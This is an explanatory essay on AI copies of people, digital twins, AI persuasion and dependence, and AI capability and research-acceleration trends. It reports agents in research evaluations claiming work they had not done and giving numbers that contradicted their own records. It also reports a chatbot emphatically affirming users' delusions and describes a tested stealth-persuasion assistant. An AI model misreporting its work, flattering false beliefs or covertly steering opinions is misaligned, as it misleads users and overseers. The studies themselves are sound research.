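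The friends' observations are more informative than the score. They noticed that the copy overdid the author's style, repeating the same greeting and the same pair of emojis. It didn't push back when someone insulted it, though the author would have. He mentioned a bachelor party trip he and a friend had taken to New Orleans, and the copy saw the exchange but didn't respond to it. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

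### Predicting a person's choices

A company that wants to know what you will buy or how you will vote needs an AI twin that gives the same answers you would, even if it doesn't text like you. Two of the largest studies of such twins appear to contradict each other.

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults and had each person's twin answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and other subjects. People don't answer surveys consistently, so the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers. In the original 2024 version, the twins scored 85% on this measure, called "relative accuracy", which means they got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

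The revised version, which uses the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the figures needed to put such a number in context.

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin given demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
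| Twin given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%, so a relative accuracy of 85% is not as close to a copy of a person as it sounds. The interview adds real information about the individual, but much less than one would think from the 85% alone.

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people's answers with those of their AI twins on 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a particular news article. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. On this measure, twins given hundreds of the person's other answers averaged 0.748, barely more than the 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629.

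The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 that they did no better than chance. The twins' answers therefore account for about 4% of the variation between people. Demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.145.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the teams calculated different correlations. Park's team compared each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, while Peng's team compared people with their twins across the whole sample, one question at a time. If 1,000 people rate music, housework and queueing from 1 to 7, most will give something like 6, 3 and 1. A twin that answers 6, 3 and 1 for everybody will match nearly every person's pattern across the three questions, but its answers won't show which of two people minds housework less. Zhang and Ma (2026), in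 *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same difference within a single set of tests. Their twins matched people's overall profiles fairly well, but most correlations on single questions were below 0.30.

The choice of questions also matters. By the Park team's count, the interviews directly contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng's team asked about subjects on which the twins had less information, such as hiring algorithms and luxury goods. A twin seems to do well on subjects close to what the person has talked about and to give generic answers on others.

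Peng's and Park's results still disagree somewhat. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's. Park's best twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. A better model may explain part of the difference, though Peng's team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no setup raised the correlation above 0.232.

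Neither team has shown that twins can predict what people do when something is at stake. Park's participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions of their choices. The best-informed twins were off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simply predicting that everyone would make the group's average choice was off by 0.28.

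### A perfect copy signs a contract

Suppose somebody solved all these problems and built a perfect copy of you. While you sleep, the copy makes a video call with your face and voice and leases a flat you would have chosen yourself. What has it taken from you?

An AI copy of you has used your likeness, meaning the way you look, sound and write. It may or may not have also used your authority, meaning the power to commit you to something. Your identical twin has your likeness but can't sign for you, while a lawyer with your power of attorney can, even if they look nothing like you. Predicting your choices correctly doesn't confer authority either, just as a husband who knows exactly which house his wife would buy still can't take out a mortgage in her name.

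In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a signature that someone else makes in your name generally binds you only if you authorised it, led the other side to believe that you had, or accepted the deal afterwards. If an AI copy of you signs a lease, the lease is a forgery if a thief built the copy, but it may bind you if you built the copy yourself and told it to find you a flat. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed it.

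So the perfect copy would be a practical threat mainly because you might have to prove that you didn't send it, which the identity checks described earlier are meant to help with. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting twins act alone only on low-stakes tasks and requiring a person's approval for anything financial or legally binding. They want separate software to enforce the limit, since a cleverly written message can override a model's instructions. It won't always be easy to tell which tasks are low-stakes. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) showed 32 social media users several ideas, including a clone that turns down invitations for its owner. Your friend would then receive a refusal that you may never have decided on, even though the task looks trivial.

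The remaining question is whether the copy is you. John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person is the same over time as far as their consciousness of past actions reaches. If Socrates asleep and Socrates awake did not share the same consciousness, he wrote, punishing the waking one for the sleeping one's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did. By Locke's test, you didn't sign the lease, because you have no memory of signing it.

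The copy also remembers your childhood, so the same test seems to make it the person you were yesterday. In the 1950s, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that having the right memories can't be enough. If one man could wake up with all of Guy Fawkes's memories, so could his brother, and they can't both be Guy Fawkes, because then they would be the same man as each other. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about whether someone continues our memories, intentions and character, rather than about identity. On his view, a perfect copy that outlived you would be closer to a way of surviving than to a theft of your identity.

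Other philosophers hold that a person is a living human animal, in which case software can't be you, however well it reproduces your childhood memories. Under all of these views, making the copy takes nothing from the person asleep in bed. You would wake up with your own memories and plans, though you might have to dispute a lease signed in your name. The idea that a copy could take your selfhood is speculative.

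### What would show that a person can be copied

The weaker claim, that a program could behave enough like you to replace you in other people's lives, can be tested. Brunet found no published study in which judges interacted with a copy for weeks or months, and proposes experiments lasting up to six months with strangers, colleagues and people close to the person copied. He also argues against marking a copy down every time it differs from the original, because the two have different experiences from the moment of copying and people don't repeat their own answers exactly. In a fair test, judges would assess whether the copy's behaviour falls within the range of what the person might have done.

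The judges would have to include partners and old friends, who would need to be free to ask anything. They may care about different things than developers have focused on. Brunet cites experiments in which people treated moral character as more essential to someone's identity than memory, and a study of 248 caregivers in which losing moral faculties made patients seem like a different person more than losing memory did. Current twins are also weak at reproducing values. Those in Peng's studies trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more relaxed about algorithms in hiring.

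If such judges spent months in contact with copies of many different people and then picked the copy over the original about half the time, that would be strong evidence that individuals can be copied. Around 400 independent judgements would narrow the margin of error to five percentage points. The copies' answers to unfamiliar questions, including choices with real money, would also have to distinguish one person from another almost as well as people's own earlier answers do. Even then the copy would not be you, because its owner could run two of them and both would pass these tests.

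## Whether AI changes people's sense of who they are

AI could affect a person's identity without anyone copying their face or voice or breaking into their bank account. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might come to think less of their own mind, or gradually take on the chatbot's opinions. This is the part of the identity prediction that Harari cares about, and it's the hardest to test.

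### Harari's argument

Harari's Davos speech, in the transcript from Digital Watch Observatory, rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. People define themselves by their ability to think, which many of them experience as words forming sentences in their heads.
2. AI already puts words in order better than many people do, and will soon beat professional authors such as Harari himself.
3. AI will take over "anything made of words", including laws, books and religions based on scripture.
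4. People who go on defining themselves by thinking in words will therefore lose their sense of who they are.

Harari's speech is more cautious than the headlines about it. He says AI thinks better than many people if thinking means putting words in order, but he isn't sure that is what thinking means. He also sees no evidence that AI can feel anything, so people who value their feelings and the wisdom they can't put into words might still have a place in the world he describes.

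The first premise fits authors better than it fits most people. Harari says he sees words when he looks into his own mind, but not everyone does. In 2008 the psychologists Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave 30 students beepers and asked them to note what was in their minds whenever the beepers went off. Only about a quarter of the samples included inner speech, and the share varied widely between students. In a 1954 study, the sociologists Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland had students answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times. Typical answers included "student", "daughter" and "Baptist". Even Descartes, whom Harari quotes, counted doubting, wanting, imagining and sensing as kinds of thinking.

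Harari's second premise is better supported, since language models already write fluent speeches and love poems in seconds. But losing to a machine doesn't usually end people's pride in a skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people still play chess and follow human championships. Some of those who had staked the most on being the best are exceptions. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat.

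Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari at Davos, pointed out that people enjoy the Olympics although machines can outrun any athlete, and said she would value his book more than one by an AI. Harari answered that people always knew cheetahs were faster, so they never built their identity on running. He then asked whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI with better advice. This doesn't answer her point, because people hire an adviser for the returns but read a memoir partly because somebody lived it. They can let an AI manage their pension and still want human authors. Advisers have more reason to worry than authors, though their loss of identity would come mainly from losing the job.

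The third premise conflates being skilled with words and having authority over them. A law professor may know more law than the judge, but only the judge can send someone to prison, because the state gave the judge that power. Harari's main religious example is Judaism, but a famous story in the Talmud counts against his argument. When Rabbi Eliezer argues with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure, a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority view stands. If a voice from heaven couldn't settle the question, it isn't obvious why an AI could settle such questions by memorising every commentary.

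Still, people can give authority away. A judge who signs whatever the software drafts is still formally in charge but lets the software decide. So the collapse that Harari predicts depends on how readily people let AI decide what they believe and do, not just on AI's skill with words. Researchers can observe how readily people defer to AI.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about people's trust in each other than about their pride. In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw making them and passing them on, as most countries do with counterfeit money.

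Dennett's reasoning starts from people's instinct to treat anything that talks sensibly as if it had beliefs and desires, a habit he had studied for half a century and called taking the "intentional stance". Companies and governments can exploit this habit with fake people who talk voters into policies that leave them even easier to manipulate. If voters learn to be suspicious, they have to doubt everyone they meet online, and some will stop paying attention. In each case they no longer give their government the informed consent that Dennett thought democracy depends on.

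Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained a chatbot on Dennett's writings to imitate him. They asked Dennett and the chatbot the same ten philosophical questions, then asked Dennett experts to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance but sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for Dennett's, as the legal philosopher John Danaher recounts on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions.

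Some commenters at Daily Nous thought Dennett had contradicted himself by calling a convincing chatbot counterfeit, because he had long argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does. The philosopher David Wallace replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. Two systems could be equally easy to predict in this way while only one of them was conscious. Danaher also rejects the charge, and adds that much of Dennett's worry would still apply even if the chatbots were people. An army of human agents paid to manipulate voters is dangerous too, and AI makes such an army easier to expand and control.

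In a more fundamental critique, *Counterfeit digital persons*, Eric Schliesser (2023) doubts that counterfeit money did society much harm. Rulers punished counterfeiting with death mainly because it threatened their control of the currency, and fake coins sometimes helped trade when real ones were scarce. He also denies that democracy rests on informed consent. Voters in large societies have never been well informed, and parties, newspapers and interest groups make up for some of what they don't know. He fears that governments will overreact and build a surveillance society to keep fake people out. This is a fair warning, given the privacy objections to personhood credentials. But parties and newspapers also have to find out what real people think, and fake people could make that harder.

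Danaher suspects that the alarm is partly self-interested. Several early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers the most, which would erode the advantage of highly educated people, including philosophers. That might explain why academics are afraid, but it can't show that they are wrong. Danaher accepts that manipulation remains a danger but doubts that it has much to do with AI seeming human, and the experiments on persuasion support him on this.

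### How far AI can shift opinions

An AI can change somebody's mind without pretending to be a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured people's agreement with political statements relevant to Britain before and after they talked to a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) further than a written message from the same model, which implies that the conversation shifted opinions by about 10 points and the message by about 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

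People in such experiments have agreed to discuss a political question with a machine, which few people do in daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a test of a more sinister possibility, an assistant that uses openings in other conversations to push a political view without saying so. The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

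| Method | Estimated change in the vote on basic income |
|---|---|
| Stealth persuasion over eight weeks | 1 point (95% confidence interval: −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 21 points |

If the researchers measured the open conversation's effect before it had time to fade, the comparison exaggerates that effect. But even if it faded as quickly as in the British experiment, about 8 points would remain after a month. Perhaps arguments work mainly when people pay attention to them, and a remark slipped into a chat about something else is easy to ignore. The result suggests that such remarks don't have large effects, but it doesn't rule out a shift of 3 points, which could decide a close referendum.

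Persuading people to act seems to differ from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a real petition with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked to one about something non-political. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, those that raised support for the petition the most did not reliably win the most signatures. Some people presumably signed without becoming much more convinced, so a signature is weak evidence that AI has changed anyone's values.

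Opinions might also converge without anyone trying to persuade, because millions of people now write with help from the same few models. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that a writing assistant slanted for or against social media changed both what people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. In a study of 36 people by Barrett Anderson and colleagues, different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT than when they used another creativity tool.

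It matters whether people become more alike or only their text does. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone with essays they wrote with a language model. Essays by different people were more similar when written with a model trained on human feedback, mainly because the model's contributions were so uniform. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written alone. All three experiments were short and used models that are now old, so they can't show how years of writing with an AI would affect someone's own style.

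### Letting AI decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked outside the laboratory, analysing 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

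Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest and you have to decide whether to support the project. An AI could convince you that the forest is scrubland, or pressure you into caring less about forests than you do. It could also draft a public comment that doesn't express your view, which you might send because you're in a hurry. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, since a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still knows where he wants to go.

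A transcript rarely shows what someone's real values are, so the researchers looked mostly for conversations with the *potential* to distort beliefs, values or actions. They then searched those conversations for signs that distortion had happened, such as an expression of regret.

| What is distorted | What makes a conversation severe | Share of conversations that were severe | Share with signs that it happened |
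|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. If the same rates held for a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs.

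The false belief usually began as the user's own suspicion, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on them, and was seldom invented by the AI. The AI agreed emphatically, and the user built on its agreement. Distorted actions often involved romantic relationships. Users asked what to text a partner or an ex, sent the AI's words unchanged, and sometimes came back regretting it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These regrets are about as close as the records come to someone losing their identity to a machine.

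Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This was still true when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. Since developers train models partly on human approval, these ratings could reward models for flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model used in such training and found that it didn't encourage or discourage disempowering answers much.

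The exact rates are uncertain. Another version of Claude did the rating, on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Real cases are so rare that even a small error rate can produce many false alarms, as with screening bank calls for cloned voices. The rates could also be too low, because the researchers must have missed people who regretted following the AI's advice and never came back to tell it.

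A larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. Someone who thinks their family is spying on them may have thought so for years, and without AI might have found a friend or an online forum that agreed. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that AI was having more influence, that people had become more willing to confide in it, or that different people were leaving ratings. The study documents that some people let an AI make judgments for them, but it can't show that AI made them willing to.

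### Companions and loneliness

The same difficulty affects the evidence on AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

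Young people who use AI companions could be lonelier than those who don't, even if the companions don't cause loneliness. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 young people are lonely for reasons unrelated to AI. Half of them try an AI companion because they are lonely, and a quarter of the other 700 try one out of curiosity. That makes 325 users, close to Gallup's 33%, and 46% of them are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Users could still be lonelier than non-users if companions relieved some of their loneliness.

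A third factor could also cause both. Gault reports that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships of any kind, even after the researchers accounted for country, gender, age and the quality of their relationship with their parents. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), which seems to describe the same survey, reports that wellbeing was more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. An unhappy home, for example, might lead a teenager both to feel lonely and to talk to an AI.

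Gallup's researchers say they can't tell these explanations apart. Their figures suggest that AI has not yet replaced friendship for most young people, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Opinions of AI friends varied widely between countries. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

### A study that would settle it

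To find out whether AI changes who people are, researchers would have to assign its use at random and follow people for years. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in loneliness, family life and everything else, so a lasting difference between them would have to come from the AI. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, along with interviews and analysis of many conversations from the same user. They cite two trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

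Hardly anyone would agree to avoid AI for five years. Researchers could instead give free subscriptions to half the participants, but many of the others would use AI anyway. If the offer changed the habits of only one person in four, the difference between the groups would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the study would need 16 times as many people to detect it.

It would be more practical to give everyone an assistant and vary how it behaves. With participants' informed consent, one version would give verdicts on their partners and write their messages for them, while another would ask what they want and leave the decision to them. This would show whether an assistant's behavior, which developers can change, affects its users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), the study would need about 6,300 people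 in each group to stay to the end.

Every six months, participants would describe themselves and their values without help from AI, answer factual questions, and say which recent decisions they regretted. The researchers would check whether people who used the same assistant were becoming more alike, and whether their values were moving towards those in its answers. They would also show participants their old answers and ask whether they endorsed the changes, since many people change their minds in five years and are glad they did. It would be worrying if a group had moved towards the assistant's values, didn't endorse the change when they saw it, and didn't move back after they stopped using the assistant.

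Harari's greatest fear at Davos was for children who talk mostly to AI "from day zero", which he called the "biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". Nobody has set up the comparison group that a scientific experiment would need, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign newborns to one. The best available substitute would be to compare children who grew up just before AI toys and tutors arrived with those who grew up just after, using places where they arrived a few years apart for reasons unrelated to the children.

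## What it would mean for AI to overtake human intelligence

Harari's claim that AI will soon write better than professional authors concerns one skill. The popular prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence is broader, but the people who make it seldom say what AI would have to surpass. The standard could be an expert at a single task, a skilled person carrying out a whole project, the best people at nearly all intellectual work, or humanity as a whole, including the companies, universities and governments through which people work together.

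| What AI would have to outperform | Has it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Experts at one task | Yes, at many tasks, including proofs of famous mathematical problems |
| A skilled person doing a whole project alone | For some projects with a checkable result, but not for open-ended research |
| The best people at nearly all intellectual work | No |
| All of humanity's institutions together | No |

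An AI that outperformed the best people at nearly all intellectual work would be a superintelligence, but it still might not outperform humanity's institutions. A scientist cleverer than all the others couldn't replace the world's universities, which run thousands of experiments at once and own the equipment. However, a company can run as many copies of an AI as it has chips for, and a million copies of an AI that was only a competent engineer might outperform most software firms. AI could therefore overtake some institutions before it overtakes the best individuals.

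### Proofs and exams

Machines have beaten the best humans at board games for decades. In 2026 they began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was found with AI and appeared in November. In the same month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Lance Fortnow, who studies computational complexity, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

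According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude, without human input, found the core of a surprisingly fast method for solving a basic logic problem. Theorists had based many other results on the assumption that no method this fast existed.

Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. No human mathematician has ever produced that much in a month. The model's failures get less attention. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

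Exam scores have risen just as fast. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Few specialists could come close to that score outside their own field, so AI probably has broader knowledge than any one person, although the exam includes only questions that somebody could already answer.

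FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, is closer to real work. It grades AI-written changes to software on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, since code can run correctly and still be too messy to maintain. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress in hours of human work. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's "time horizon" is the human task time at which that chance is 50%.

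Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It would succeed at 67% of six-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks, but only 33% of 24-hour tasks. The hours are how long a person would need, so the model may finish in minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR estimate of "at least" 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate was near the limit of what METR's tasks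 could measure.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because in March METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours. The upper figure of 66 hours therefore comes from extending the curve well past the data. The human times for the long tasks are also the least certain, because in January METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the others.

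METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the earlier version as four months, which means eightfold growth in a year. For 2019 to 2025 as a whole, Cotra puts the rate at a little less than two doublings a year, or somewhat under fourfold annual growth.

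The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

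Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is because tasks that take people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

### Work with no answer key

AI agents can already complete some whole projects. In one experiment in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store with only one human intervention, which was avoidable. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

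AI agents do much worse when the project is to find something out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and more for experiments. Those researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

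The two agents did all the engineering themselves. They proposed ideas much like the original authors', but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws along the way, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

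Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-led the project, are known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the best. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on a repeat of one test, and people using different methods have reached similar results.

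For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents then wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique that human researchers had recently invented. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique did.

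Newer models haven't closed the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. But when Hong tried them on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its November tests, METR had models design new evaluations of AI, among other tasks, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

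AI can settle VP ≠ VNP and still write papers that score 1 out of 6, most likely because proofs are easier to check than research directions. Rewarding a model for correct solutions works well when a program can verify a proof or run some code, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a research direction is worth a year of work.

The search for high-ranking elliptic curves lies somewhere in between. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions, apart from a finite number. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. With AI, searchers reached 30 and 31 in August 2026 and have since found three curves of rank at least 32 among roughly 10 billion billion candidates, according to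 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set rank 30 as a challenge in the hope that an AI would need a useful new idea to reach it. Claude reached it, but all the record curves come from a geometric technique that Elkies devised in 2006. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and more searching won't settle it. This is weak evidence that AI lags behind people, because no human has had the necessary idea either. But it shows that breaking a years-old record may take much less originality than it seems.

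### When AI does the research

AI is getting better at AI research. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. Better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Forecasters summarise the balance in a number called r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software quality is roughly how much a laboratory can get out of a given set of chips, so after one doubling of quality the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Quality is proportional to E^r, where E is the total research effort to date.

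Suppose AI does all the research, the chips stay the same, and the first doubling of quality takes 12 months. If r is 2, each doubling of quality requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Because the total is larger after the first doubling, the second requires 1.41 times as much new research as the first. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long, which is about 8.5 months.

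If r is 0.5, each doubling of quality requires quadrupling the cumulative research. Each doubling therefore takes four times as much new work as the one before, but the AI doing the work is only twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
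| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If r stayed at 2, each doubling would take so much less time than the last that an infinite number would fit into 41 months. No program can be infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point. The dispute is about how far software would improve before it did.

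This model's largest omission is experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the chips. Suppose research depends equally on labour and computing power, so that output grows with the square root of each. Twice the labour on the same chips then yields only 1.41 times as much research, and with r at 2 every doubling takes 12 months, so progress no longer accelerates. Better software also reduces the computing power some experiments need, which would restore some of the acceleration, as would buying more chips.

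The model also doesn't account for data that AI can't produce by thinking, such as the results of a biology experiment. And it assumes people do none of the research. If they still did a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI could make the research at most ten times faster.

Estimates of r are too rough to settle the matter. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. The second doubling would take almost three years at the bottom of that range and about seven months at the top. These estimates are based on the record of human researchers, and AI may run out of ideas at a different rate.

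### How much of the research AI does already

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the narrowest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

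"Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. One weakness of these figures is that Claude graded its own contribution. The percentage can also rise suddenly when many tasks cross a threshold together, so 26% doesn't mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold in six months.

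The share is also a poor guide to speed. If AI made 26% of the work take no time and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined speed directly, with access to the company's internal evidence, and found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

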